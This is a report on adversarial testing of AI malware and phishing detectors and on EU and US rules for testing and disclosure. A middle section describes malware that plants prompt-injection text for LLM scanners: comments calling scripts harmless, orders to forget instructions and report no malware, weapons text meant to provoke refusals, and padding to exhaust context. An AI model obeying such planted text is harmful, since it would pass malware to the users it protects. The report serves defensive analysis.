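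For its ATT&CK Evaluations, MITRE selects real attackers each year, reproduces their known techniques in a simulated intrusion and records what each product detects, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025). The test follows an intrusion through many steps, so it can show whether a product catches an intruder who got past the first layer. Since 2024 it has also recorded how many alerts a product raises. But because the simulation copies what a known group has done before, it does not show what that group would do after studying the product.

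MITRE publishes detailed results instead of a ranking, so vendors can choose the most flattering interpretation. In 2023 Palo Alto Networks claimed the only perfect score, while CrowdStrike and Microsoft each reported 100% coverage by counting detections differently, according to Techzine. Allie Mellen, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, warned buyers not to trust claims of 100%. She said vendors making them may have shown only favourable parts of the results or used settings unrealistic in normal use, SecurityWeek reported.

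Three large vendors withdrew from the 2025 round: Microsoft in June, and SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks in September. SentinelOne (2025) said it wanted to devote its product and engineering staff to other priorities, and the other two gave similar reasons. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* counted 11 participants, down from 19 the year before.

MITRE's chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, gave Infosecurity Magazine a fuller explanation. He agreed that taking part requires a lot of staff time, and said that MITRE tries to make the test harder each year and may have gone too far. The 2025 round included attacks on cloud systems for the first time. Clancy also said that MITRE had let lapse a forum where vendors helped set the test's objectives. Another explanation, from critics in the industry, was that vendors had been spending heavily on the test for publicity rather than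 to improve security.

Whatever the main reason, the withdrawals show a weakness of voluntary testing. A vendor that expects a poor or expensive result can stay away, which leaves buyers with no result to compare. Organisers who want to keep vendors involved also have a reason not to make the test too demanding.

### What a result predicts about service

A detector that withstands altered versions of known attacks may still miss new ones. Zaro (2026) originally planned to use altered attacks as a stand-in for new ones, with a few unfamiliar attacks as a check. The altered attacks proved a poor substitute, so Zaro made that finding the subject of the paper, *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*.

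Zaro trained four kinds of network detector and set each to flag about 1% of harmless flows. All four caught at least 99.9% of ordinary known attacks. Zaro then altered only the features of those attacks that an attacker could control. In a separate experiment, for each of six attack families, Zaro retrained every detector without that family and measured how much of it the detector caught.

| Type of model | Altered versions of known attacks caught | Families left out of training caught |
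|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.7% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost | 99.7% | 40.2% |
| Convolutional network | 90.9% | 25.8% |
| Transformer | About 95% | 22.8% |

Random forest and XGBoost, which both combine many decision trees, did equally well on altered attacks, but one caught almost twice as much of the unfamiliar traffic as the other. A buyer who compared only their robustness scores would have missed this difference. The gap appeared again for every model on a second dataset. The exact percentages will not carry over to a company's own traffic, because both datasets come from simulated networks and the alterations were to features, but it is probably still a mistake to use one test in place of the other.

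A good result therefore suggests only that the detector should resist the kinds of change the testers tried, when made by attackers with similar knowledge and no more time or computing power. This protection can end abruptly, as it did with Magika, whose adversarial training failed as soon as the attacker changed a few more bytes than the developers had planned for.

A bad result is in one way more conclusive than a good one. If testers produced working malware that gets through, a real attacker with the same access could do so too, and further testing won't change that. But few of these researchers tested a complete product, and fooling one model may not be enough to get past one. Kaspersky argues this about its own product, and getting past Gmail took extra work on its other checks.

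Bad results also go out of date when a vendor makes a real repair. The 90% rate against Magika applies to a model that Gmail no longer uses. A buyer who reads about an old bypass should ask the vendor what it changed and whether anyone has attacked the new version.

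## How often attackers adapt to AI detectors

The more attackers adapt to AI detectors, the more useful adversarial testing becomes. Nobody has a reliable figure for how many attackers adapt. The limited evidence comes from a few studies of working detectors, some malicious files that contain messages for AI systems, and security companies' accounts of how attackers use AI.

### What fooled a commercial phishing detector

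Most of the strongest laboratory attacks use gradients to calculate which changes will lower a detector's score. At a research seminar in July 2022, several people from industry remarked that "real attackers guess" instead. Giovanni Apruzzese, Hyrum Anderson and colleagues checked this claim in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022) by searching the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI. They found no incident that involved adversarial examples, whether made with gradients or by other means.

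Apruzzese and colleagues then asked a security company for data from its deep-learning detector of phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify roughly 9,000 samples, and experts had to check them by hand. Most were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers attribute most of the detector's failures to "natural" changes that its developers could not have predicted, which sounds more like concept drift than evasion. They examined a small subset of the remaining pages and found tricks that attackers have used for decades and that still worked.

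The study is good evidence that low-effort tricks work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses high-effort ones. The researchers had to infer the attackers' methods from the finished pages, and as *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) points out, the only way to be certain would be to ask the attacker. The sample also consisted of pages that the detector could not classify confidently. If an attacker had adjusted a page until the detector confidently classified it as legitimate, that page would not have reached an expert. Apruzzese and colleagues write "We cannot prove it (yet)" in their slides about whether real attackers compute gradients.

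*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), by different researchers, cites this finding to argue that gradient attacks on network intrusion detectors are impractical. It adds that outsiders do not have the model and cannot easily query the detector, so the most practical attacks are simple changes made blind. These reasons are sensible, but the paper repeats the earlier finding that evidence is lacking and does not report a new search for it.

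An attacker can search systematically without computing gradients. Nasr and colleagues, who attacked Gmail's file-type model, note that an attacker could try random changes and keep whichever works best. This takes more attempts than using gradients, and the attacker needs some response from the detector to learn from.

Large platforms try to hide how their detectors respond to attackers. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, Facebook's spam detection has four layers, and the early ones block attackers who probe it with large numbers of queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The system also delays its response, so a spammer may not know which message triggered it or whether machine learning was involved. Few malicious actions get past every layer, and those that do take much effort. A small company's email filter is probably much easier to get past.

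### What this means for testing

These findings support both sides of the argument about testing. If simple tricks are enough, attackers have little reason to use complicated ones, and a vendor gains little from spending months testing against white-box attacks that may never occur. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. This supports releasing a detector without the most elaborate tests.

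If decades-old tricks still fool a commercial detector, its vendor could have found the weakness with little effort. The vendor would only have to list the known tricks, apply them to a few hundred malicious pages and check which pages the detector misses.

A 2021 contest suggests that testers need not be experts in machine learning. Contestants had to get phishing pages past a detector they could not inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winning team and the third-placed team both relied only on what they knew about phishing. The winners used 320 queries and were the last to submit a solution, while the third-placed team used 608 and was the first. Researchers usually measure an attacker's effort in queries, but a criminal might use twice as many to finish sooner. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from leading security conferences between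 2019 and 2021, and found only three that gave any cost in money and none that counted people's time.

It is harder to predict what attackers will do once vendors have blocked the simple tricks. Some will give up or choose a victim with a weaker detector, but those who want a particular victim may put more effort into a better attack. Sophisticated evasion may therefore be rare partly because simple tricks still work against many detectors. It makes sense to save resource-intensive tests for critical products that have already passed the simpler ones.

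### Malware with messages for AI analysts

Detectors built on language models are vulnerable to prompt injection. JFrog's *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* explains that the model receives its instructions and the suspicious file as a single stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. Attackers have begun putting messages to the model in their files. These messages do nothing when the program runs, so they are unusually clear evidence that the attacker expected an AI detector.

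*Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) traces the technique to a malicious script from January 2025. A comment at the top, addressed to AI systems, falsely describes the script as harmless code that does some arithmetic. Over the next 15 months, Cisco's threat research group Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine unrelated scripts from at least four attackers, who could copy it in seconds without any knowledge of machine learning.

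Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a half-finished program that someone uploaded anonymously to VirusTotal in early June 2025. It contained text telling any AI system to forget its instructions and report that it had found no malware. When Check Point tried it on two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, both ignored the text and carried on with their analysis. The company could only speculate about why the program's author had included it.

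In another case, from late 2025, a package on npm, a public library of JavaScript code, stole passwords and other secrets from developers' computers. It included a one-line message to the reader that the code was legitimate. Koi Security, which found the package, did not know whether the message had fooled any product. Koi's own scanner looks for such messages and flagged the package because of this one.

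Simply publishing new versions of the package seems to have helped this attacker more. A security project had flagged version 1.1.6 in February 2024, but the attacker kept releasing versions with the same malicious behaviour. Vulnerability databases continued to list only the old version, and npm removed none of the new ones. By December 2025 the package had 18,988 downloads, according to The Hacker News (2025). Some of those were probably automated, so the number of victims is likely to be smaller.

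In 2026 attackers started trying to make the model stop analyzing a file. Developers train language models to refuse requests about weapons of mass destruction, so a scanner might abandon a file that contains one. Malicious Python packages included such text in June, along with fake instructions to the model. According to an analysis quoted in Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, this is likely to work only in "weak pipelines" that do not mark the file as untrusted.

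*GuardBreaker* (2026), by the security company ESET, reports the same idea in an attack by UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, on a target in Ukraine. It also mentions an npm package that repeated one phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently so that the model would reach its text limit before the malicious part. ESET presents all of these as attempts, not as known successes. The Ukrainian case still shows that a group running real operations thought AI detection likely enough to add a line of text to counter it.

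Fetterman reports how well such messages work. Talos collected 84 samples from four malware families between January 2025 and July 2026, and the best techniques pushed the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. The average technique must have done worse, and a complete product may have other ways to catch the file, but 35% is high for something that takes almost no effort to add. Fetterman also notes that the message has to be in plain text for the model to read it, so defenders can search for it.

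ESET advises companies to find out what their AI tools do when the model refuses to answer or fails to finish, and to treat a missing answer as a reason for further checks, according to the Japanese outlet ITmedia (2026). A scanner that records a refusal as "no malware found" has a serious flaw, which vendors can find with one test file.

ESET's Juraj Janosik told Help Net Security (*Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*, 2026) that attackers will adapt to AI as they have to every other defence in the past four decades, and that simpler layers of protection may be cheaper and more reliable than complex AI models. ESET sells layered protection, so it has an interest in this view, but the cases above are consistent with it.

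### Is AI making evasion cheaper?

Kyle Avery of the security firm Outflank trained an open language model to write malware that got past Microsoft Defender about 8% of the time, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI malware can now evade Microsoft Defender*. Windows Central reported that the work took about three months and cost $1,500 to $1,600. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that AI has sped up attackers' development of malware that keeps changing its form. It also lists four malware families that use AI for disguise, but describes such uses as "often experimental".

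At Avery's 8% success rate, an attacker who generates 30 files has about a 92% chance of getting at least one through, assuming each file's chance is independent. The attacker would need a private copy of the product to test them on, because failed attempts against a real victim could raise alerts. Avery's result dates from 2025, and newer models may get more files through.

Much of the AI-written disguise that Google describes uses old techniques. One malware family used against Ukrainian organisations contains 32 separate checks of whether the computer is on daylight saving time, apparently as harmless-looking filler. Spammers were padding their messages with innocent words more than 20 years ago. AI mainly saves the attacker from writing the filler. That could still matter because, according to a comment reproduced by Apruzzese and colleagues, the expensive part of evasion is building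 a tool that produces varied attacks with no recognisable pattern.

Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* describes an attacker who used AI to develop tools and test them against endpoint detection products, which monitor individual computers for intrusions. People still directed the work. This is full adaptation because the attacker checked the tools against real defences before using them. Sophos noticed because an unfamiliar computer appeared in a customer's account and set off alerts from a folder named "test". A more careful attacker would have tested on a machine that did not report to Sophos, and Sophos would not have noticed.

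None of this establishes how much cheaper evasion has become for ordinary criminals. Google gives only examples, and Avery is a specialist whose three months of labour would have cost far more than the computing.

### Why low counts are weak evidence

A successful evasion is less likely to be recorded than a failed one. Suppose 50 of 1,000 attacks are adapted to the victim's detector, and victims eventually record 90% of the ordinary attacks but only 10% of the adapted ones. Adapted attacks would then make up about 0.6% of the recorded attacks (5 of 860), although they were 5% of all attacks.

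| | Attacks launched | Chance of being recorded | Attacks recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 950 | 90% | 855 |
| Adapted | 50 | 10% | 5 |

Adapted attacks make up 5% of the total but only 0.6% of the records. In general, if *a* is the true share of adapted attacks, and *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the chances that victims record an adapted and an ordinary attack, then

share in the records = *a* *r*₁ / (*a* *r*₁ + (1 − *a*) *r*₂).

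Estimating the true share of adapted attacks from these records requires the ratio of *r*₁ to *r*₂, which nobody knows. The same records would fit a true share of 0.6% if victims recorded both kinds of attack equally often, and about 37% if adapted attacks were 100 times less likely to be recorded, so a low count doesn't show that adapted attacks are rare.

A low count is better evidence that an evasion is rare for some kinds of evasion than for others. A message to an AI analyst stays in the file in plain language, so anyone who later obtains the file can find it, even if the message worked. Low counts of these messages are therefore fairly good evidence that they are still uncommon. But a file that an attacker has adjusted to evade one product may look like any other malware, even to someone who has it, so a low count of such files is very little evidence that they are rare.

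Publicity, by contrast, makes adaptation look more common than it is. Security companies write about new and strange attacks because readers like them and they help sell products. A dozen articles about malware containing text about nuclear weapons may describe only two or three campaigns.

### Better data

Researchers can reduce the selection problem by starting from attacks that detectors are known to have missed. *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails* did this with messages that employees at five companies reported over ten months. The researchers confirmed that 1,551 were malicious, or about 31 per company per month, and all of them had passed every security layer. This count still leaves out messages that also fooled the employees. The researchers had to build a tool to get around *cloaking*, in which a phishing site identifies automated visitors and hides its real content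 from them. Cloaking is an adaptation to scanners in general, and attackers can use it without studying any particular product.

Later rescans of files that a detector had passed, like those by Joyce and colleagues, could do the same for malware. They would be more informative if someone also examined why each file got through. A detector may miss a file because it is new, or because an attacker changed a known file to get past it. Comparing the file with earlier versions that the detector caught would help tell these cases apart, especially if the only differences are in parts that the detector reads but the program does not use.

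Investigators who review a breach could record what each detector reported about the first malicious file, including its score, and keep the file for later analysis. If they did this for every breach they handled, not only the interesting ones, the results would give the share of those breaches in which attackers had adapted to a detector. Apruzzese and colleagues also call for research into the forensics of adversarial examples, so that investigators could recognise changes made deliberately to evade a detector.

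Vendors already have another useful source in their records of the files customers scan. A run of nearly identical files from one account, with scores that fall step by step, would suggest somebody is testing against the product. Vendors could publish how often they see this without naming anyone. The figure would be a minimum, since an attacker who runs the product offline or tests against a substitute model leaves no such record.

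## What the law requires vendors to test and disclose

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies directly in every member state. Since 11 September 2026, it has required vendors that sell software in the EU to tell the authorities when they learn that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in one of their products. From 11 December 2027, it also requires them to test their products and to repair and publish vulnerabilities. The Act covers nearly every kind of connected product, from baby monitors to firewalls. Evasion and poisoning do not appear in its list of security requirements, so people have to work out how its general wording applies to AI detectors.

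The European Commission, the EU's executive body, published guidance on the act on 27 July 2026. The guidance is not binding, but the law firm Jones Day (2026) expects the authorities that supervise products to consult it so that they interpret the rules consistently. The United States has no comparable general law and relies mainly on punishing vendors for false claims.

### Which detectors the Cyber Resilience Act covers

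A malware detector that customers install on their laptops is clearly a product under the European Union's act. Any part of it that runs on the vendor's servers also counts if the vendor designed that software and the product needs it to perform one of its functions, so a vendor can't avoid the rules just by moving the model from the laptop to the cloud.

However, the act usually doesn't cover software that customers only access remotely, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. An email filter that runs entirely on its vendor's servers may therefore fall outside the act, while the same filter sold as a device for the customer's server room would be covered. This distinction makes little sense for security, because an attacker would face the same model in both cases. A separate EU directive requires larger cloud providers to manage their own security risks, but it doesn't regulate their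 services as products.

Free software is also covered if its vendor makes money from it in some other way, as when an antivirus company sells its users' data. A university that publishes a detector and earns nothing from it generally has no duties. The European Union also exempts products developed exclusively for national security or defence, for which Taddeo and colleagues wanted the strictest testing. Each member state can set its own rules for these products.

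### Who checks the product

Makers of ordinary products can assess their own compliance. The act has stricter rules for "important" products, which it divides into two classes. Class I includes software that searches for, removes or quarantines malicious software. Class II, the stricter of the two, includes firewalls and intrusion detection systems.

| Product | Category | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
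| Malware detector | Important, class I | The vendor, if it fully applies a recognised standard or certification scheme; otherwise an outside body |
| Network intrusion detector | Important, class II | An outside body, or a suitable EU certification scheme |
| Spam filter that does not look for malware | Probably not on the list | The vendor |

A product's category depends on its main function, so a word processor with a small built-in malware scanner is not classified as an "important product". Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidance, adds that modules a vendor sells separately count as separate products. A company that sells backup and malware detection on separate subscriptions would have to classify each one.

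A recognised standard here normally means a *harmonised standard*, a European standard that the EU has officially listed as a way to comply with a particular law. None had been listed for this act by 27 July 2026, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), an independent guide. If that does not change, most makers of malware detectors will need an outside assessment as well. Addleshaw Goddard advises companies to book early because the assessment bodies have limited capacity. (Makers of open-source detectors can still assess themselves if they publish their technical documentation.)

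An outside body can examine how the vendor designed the product and how it handles vulnerabilities. The vendor chooses and pays this body, an arrangement Anderson criticised in the older Common Criteria scheme. European Union authorities can also buy products under a cover identity and inspect them, so at least some checks need not depend on an examiner the vendor picked.

### Does the act require adversarial testing before sale?

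Before selling a product, a vendor must assess its security risks and design it accordingly. The vendor must keep the risk assessment and test reports in a technical file. The European Union also requires products to be "without known exploitable vulnerabilities" when they go on sale. None of these provisions mentions an evasion rate or an attacker who adapts.

There is still a good argument that a detector's maker has to test for evasion. The risk assessment must consider the product's purpose and foreseeable use. A malware detector examines files from people who want to evade detection, so an assessment that ignored evasion would leave out the most obvious risk. Orrick also reports that vendors are not allowed to judge the remaining risk by their own risk tolerance, commercial strategy or costs. A vendor would therefore find it hard to defend accepting a 12% evasion rate only because a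 lower limit would delay the launch.

The counterargument is that the act protects the product itself from attack, since most of its requirements concern things like access control, encryption and secure updates. On this reading, a detector that nobody can tamper with meets the requirements even if it misses a lot of malware, because a poor detection rate is a matter of quality rather than security. This is a reasonable reading of the list of requirements, but it fits less well with one of the act's grounds for treating products as important, which is that they perform "functions critical to the cybersecurity of other products". If failure to detect were irrelevant, it would be odd to assess detectors more strictly on that ground. The requirements do not apply until December 2027, so no court has had to choose between the two readings.

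Another problem with the ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities is that a vendor that never looks for bypasses may not know of any. The European Commission's draft guidance from March 2026 interprets "known" broadly. A vulnerability is known if it appears in a public database such as the CVE list. Even without a CVE identifier, it may be known because a researcher told the vendor privately, reliable media reported it prominently, or the vendor's own tests found it. The draft gives the vendor a limited time to confirm a report before it has to act.

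A vendor that does no testing can launch more easily than one that tests its detector, finds five bypasses and must decide what to do about each. The duties to assess risks and test regularly should reduce this advantage, since the authorities can ask to see the paperwork. How much they reduce it will depend on whether the authorities expect that paperwork to cover evasion.

Taken literally, the ban would also stop the sale of almost every detector, because researchers can usually find a way past one. The act avoids this by tying the ban to the vendor's risk assessment. The European Commission's draft leaves the vendor to decide whether a newly discovered vulnerability needs a fix before sale, taking into account how severe it is, how easily attackers could exploit it and what harm it could do. The Commission also notes that some vulnerabilities work only in a laboratory or a simulation and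 would not arise in normal operation. This would probably exclude many of the academic attacks that alter a list of features without producing a working program. Skylight's technique worked on real malware, so a technique like it would not be excluded on these grounds, provided that a bypass counts as a vulnerability at all.

European Union member states that want clearer requirements have limited room to set their own. They may not block the sale of a compliant product by adding security requirements on matters the act already covers, so a member state probably could not make adversarial testing compulsory for every detector on its market. It could still require such testing for detectors that its ministries or public hospitals buy.

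### Testing and updating after release

The vendor must apply "effective and regular tests and reviews" of a product's security for as long as it supports the product. The support period is at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. According to Orrick, repeating the same tests at intervals is not enough under the final guidance. Vendors must regularly consider whether new threats or vulnerabilities call for new tests, and riskier products need more frequent testing. If the act covers evasion, a vendor could not rely indefinitely on replaying the same list of known bypasses.

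The act treats a product with a "substantial modification" as a new product that needs a new assessment. According to Addleshaw Goddard, updates usually do not count unless they change the product's purpose or introduce new security risks. If every retrained model counted, a vendor that updates its detector daily could never keep up. Even a security fix can count if it creates a risk the vendor did not foresee in its original assessment. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, welcomed the final guidance partly because it makes disproportionate paperwork for routine fixes less likely.

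A vendor can foresee that it will retrain its detector, so it should be able to cover normal retraining in the original assessment. It can also foresee that retraining may make the detector miss malware it used to catch, as Ghiani and colleagues found, and could explain there how it will check for this. The vendor would then need a new assessment only for bigger changes, such as sending customers' files to an outside service for the first time.

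The act also allows the kind of trial that supporters of early release want. Vendors may supply unfinished software that doesn't yet comply, for a limited period and only for testing, if a visible notice makes this clear. A vendor could use this exception to run a new detector beside a customer's existing one, but not to avoid the rules by selling the product as a permanent "beta".

### What vendors must publish

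The European Union requires vendors to have a coordinated disclosure policy, give researchers a contact address, fix vulnerabilities without delay and normally provide security updates free of charge. Once an update is available, vendors must publish a description of the vulnerability, the products it affects, its severity and what users should do. In justified cases, they may delay publication until users have had a chance to install the fix.

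If these rules had applied in 2019, and if the Cylance bypass counted as a vulnerability, BlackBerry would have had to say which products the bypass affected. But the duty to publish begins when a fix is available, so BlackBerry would not have had to announce that the home edition was still exposed.

Another provision may help users more before anything goes wrong, because it requires a product's instructions to describe known or foreseeable circumstances in which using it may lead to significant security risks. A detector's instructions could reasonably warn against using it as the only protection on an important machine, and might also list the file types it does not examine.

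Vendors do not have to publish their test results. Test reports go into the technical file, which the authorities can demand to see but must treat as confidential where it contains trade secrets. Buyers see only the CE marking, the symbol showing that a product complies with EU rules. Detectors with evasion rates of 5% and 40% could both carry it. The act may remove some very bad products from the market, but it does little to help buyers choose among the rest, which was the problem Anderson described with used cars.

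A vendor that breaks the main security or reporting rules faces a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For a company with €4 billion in revenue, the maximum is €100 million. Small companies cannot be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline described below, but their other duties still apply.

### The duty to report attacks

The reporting rules already apply. They cover vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security.

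| Report | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available | Within one month of the fuller notification |

According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting, the vendor files each report once, through a single online platform. The report goes to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to the national incident response team in the country where the vendor has its main EU establishment. That team shares it with its counterparts wherever the product is available. In exceptional cases it may delay sharing, for example when a fix is about to appear and sharing the report early would increase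 the danger. A vendor with no establishment in the EU reports to the team in the country of its authorised representative or, failing that, of its importer, its distributor or its largest group of users, in that order.

The reporting duty covers products that were on sale before the rules took effect. It also continues after a vendor stops supporting a product, according to Addleshaw Goddard, although the duty to fix vulnerabilities does not. Vendors need not report exploitation they knew about before 11 September 2026, but they must report exploitation they learn of later, even if they already knew of the vulnerability.

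The vendor must also inform affected customers, and where appropriate all customers, and tell them how to protect themselves. The European Union sets no deadline in hours for this, but the national team may inform customers itself if the vendor is too slow. The European Commission's March draft explains that vendors can inform customers without informing the public. A vendor may limit the technical details to the customers concerned, particularly where publication could help other attackers.

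All the early deadlines depend on when the vendor "becomes aware". Under the final guidance, this happens when an initial assessment gives the vendor a reasonable degree of certainty, according to cyberresilienceact.eu. A customer's complaint does not necessarily start the reporting period, but under the draft guidance vendors were to assess suspicious events immediately, so leaving a complaint unread for days would be risky. The reporting platform opened without a field for when a vendor became aware of an exploited vulnerability, according to the same guide, so vendors will have to prove this from their own records.

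Vendors must report only what they know about, which is a weakness for AI detectors because a vendor that collects little information about its product's misses will have little to report. Every two years, ENISA must submit a report on trends to the Cooperation Group, an EU cybersecurity body, with the first due by September 2028. The act does not require ENISA to publish it. The report could give officials a first picture of how often attackers exploit security products in Europe, but it would count only the attacks that vendors discovered and decided were reportable.

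### Must a vendor report a bypass that criminals are using?

Suppose a customer in Spain tells a vendor on Monday 2 November 2026 that ransomware has encrypted its files. By 10:00 on Tuesday, the vendor's analysts have confirmed that their detector missed the ransomware because the attackers had added harmless content to it. The same method gets most of the other malware they test past the detector.

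If the vendor has to report this, its early warning is due by 10:00 on Wednesday and its fuller notification by 10:00 on Friday. If it releases an update on 10 November, it must file its final report by 24 November. It must also tell affected customers about the problem and any steps they can take in the meantime, such as turning on a second scanner.

Whether a vendor has to report a bypass depends mainly on whether the bypass is a "vulnerability", which the European Union's act defines as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. That question is still open. Under the EU definition, a vulnerability is actively exploited when reliable evidence shows that an attacker has used it against a system without the owner's consent, and the Spanish case supplies that evidence.

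Read literally, the definition of a vulnerability covers a detector that lets most malware through after a simple change. The detector is susceptible to that change, and criminals have exploited this weakness. Unlike CVE rule 4.1.6, the definition has no exception for imperfect detection.

But the literal reading is too broad. Every malicious file that a detector misses exploits some weakness, so a large vendor might have to file thousands of reports a day, more than the national teams could read. The act's introduction gives weaknesses in a product's identification and authentication functions as examples of exploited vulnerabilities. Such flaws let an intruder into the product itself, whereas a detector that misjudges a file has not obviously been broken into.

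The text leaves the question open. The most workable reading seems to be that vendors should report a technique that works repeatedly and has a cause they can identify, but not a single missed file. On that reading, the vendor in the example should report. Reporting is also safer if the vendor is unsure, because filing a report does not in itself increase its liability, while failing to file a required one can lead to a large fine. A vendor that decides it has no duty to report can still do so voluntarily, but a voluntary report does not oblige it to tell its customers anything.

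SAFECode, a software industry group, advises vendors to sort such cases by asking whether anyone has exploited the flaw in their own product, how reliable the evidence is, and whether they can tell a malicious attack from a researcher's test.

| What happened | Must the vendor report it? |
|---|---|
| A researcher finds a working bypass, and there is no sign that criminals have used it | No |
| The detector misses one new malicious file for no clear reason | Probably not |
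| Criminals use a repeatable bypass and infect a customer | Unclear, but there is a strong case for reporting |
| Criminals use the same bypass, but another layer stops the malware | Less clear |
| Criminals use a malformed file to crash the detector and infect a customer | Yes |
| An intruder corrupts the vendor's training data | Probably, as a severe incident |

The fourth case is harder because the act's definition requires only that someone exploited the vulnerability, while its introduction describes a security breach that affected users or other people. If the customer's backup scanner caught the ransomware, there may have been no such breach.

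Poisoning fits the act's rules on severe incidents better than evasion fits its rules on vulnerabilities. According to the act's introduction, a severe incident affects a vendor's development, production or maintenance in a way that could increase the risk to users. Training is part of producing a detector, so an intruder who changed the labels in the training data would probably cause a severe incident. It is less clear whether an attacker would cause one by uploading disguised malware to a public service from which the vendor collects its data, without ever entering the vendor's systems.

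Some vendors license their detection engine from another company. According to Addleshaw Goddard, such a vendor must report a flaw in the engine only if attackers have exploited it in the vendor's own product. The vendor would still have to address the flaw and tell the engine's maker about it, unless the maker already knows. One bypass of a popular engine could therefore lead to one report or a dozen, depending on how many vendors can trace an attack to their own product.

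### Why the AI Act mostly misses detectors

Article 15 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their lifecycle. Where appropriate, their security measures should address attacks such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. This is close to what supporters of adversarial testing want for detectors.

Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems. An AI component can qualify as high-risk if it is a safety component in critical infrastructure, such as a system that manages water pressure at a waterworks. Under Recital 55, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify as safety components, which excludes a malware detector protecting the same waterworks. Recitals explain a law and do not create rules, but courts use them to interpret its articles.

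This exclusion has a practical justification, since security teams need to replace detectors quickly and more compliance work could slow them down. Still, it is strange that the EU's most explicit rule about deliberate attempts to deceive AI systems doesn't cover the systems that face them most often.

A few security tools might be high-risk for other reasons. For example, a program that watches employees' behaviour for signs of theft could fall under the AI Act's rules on monitoring workers. To avoid duplicate requirements, a product covered by both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the security part of the AI Act's Article 15 if it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements and its compliance declaration shows the level of protection that Article 15 demands. The article's requirements on accuracy and robustness still apply separately.

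### Who pays when a detector fails

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defects, even if the manufacturer was not careless. Courts can consider security requirements when deciding whether a product is defective, and a missing security update can count as a defect. A manufacturer cannot avoid liability just because a criminal exploited the defect.

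Most victims of a failed detector could not claim under the directive, which weakens the incentive it gives vendors to test. It compensates people, not companies, for injury, damage to property and the loss of data that they do not use for professional purposes. A family that loses its photographs to ransomware might have a claim, but a manufacturer that loses a week's production would have to rely on its contract with the vendor or on other national law.

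Even the family would have to show that the detector was defective and that the defect caused the loss. Nobody can reasonably expect a detector to catch everything, so one missed file would probably not be enough to show a defect. The family would have a better case if the vendor had known about a simple, repeatable bypass for months without fixing it. Manufacturers also have a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, but this would be hard to use for an evasion technique that researchers had already published.

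### The United States: testing as support for claims

No general federal law in the United States requires a vendor to test a detector adversarially before selling it. Government departments and other large customers can require tests in their contracts. Otherwise, a vendor's main legal risk comes from what it tells customers and investors.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive customers, and it expects companies to have evidence for factual claims before making them. In 2024 it brought a case against Evolv, whose AI scanners check for weapons at entrances to schools and other buildings. The FTC accused the company of exaggerating how well the scanners found weapons and ignored harmless items. In one incident the agency described, a school's scanner missed a seven-inch knife that an attacker then used to stab a student. The settlement bars Evolv from making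 unsupported claims about what its scanners can detect, and it gave some schools the right to cancel their contracts.

Evolv's scanners look for physical weapons, but the company's claims about them resemble those of software vendors. A vendor that advertises that its detector stops 99% of unknown attacks should be able to produce a test that supports the figure. A test on a fixed sample of old malware would be poor evidence for a claim that attackers cannot evade the product.

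In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused Intrusion Inc., a cybersecurity company in Texas, of misleading investors about its main product, Shield. Such cases give listed companies a reason to describe their products accurately, but they do not set a standard for how well those products must work. The SEC's role is to protect investors, so a private company that makes the same exaggerated claim only to its customers may never attract the agency's attention.

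The SEC also sued SolarWinds in 2023, after hackers hid malicious code in updates to the company's network management software. It accused SolarWinds of misleading investors about its security. A judge dismissed most of the case in 2024 but allowed a claim about a security statement on the company's website to continue. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025, so no court decided whether that statement was fraudulent, and companies learned little about how far they can go in praising their own security. The rules against misleading investors did not change, but the SEC's decision may make other companies less worried about a similar case.

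Policing advertising claims works reasonably well against a vendor that gives a specific false number, but badly against one that promises "next-generation protection" and publishes no figures. The second vendor needs no test to support its advertising, so this approach can reward vendors for being vague rather than measuring carefully.

### Voluntary standards

The most detailed advice on attacks against AI is voluntary for vendors. NIST's classification of attacks, AI 100-2, gives testers common terms but does not set a pass mark. The British government's 2025 code of practice on AI security asks developers to test the security of their systems before release. ETSI, a European standards organisation, developed this code into a standard, EN 304 223.

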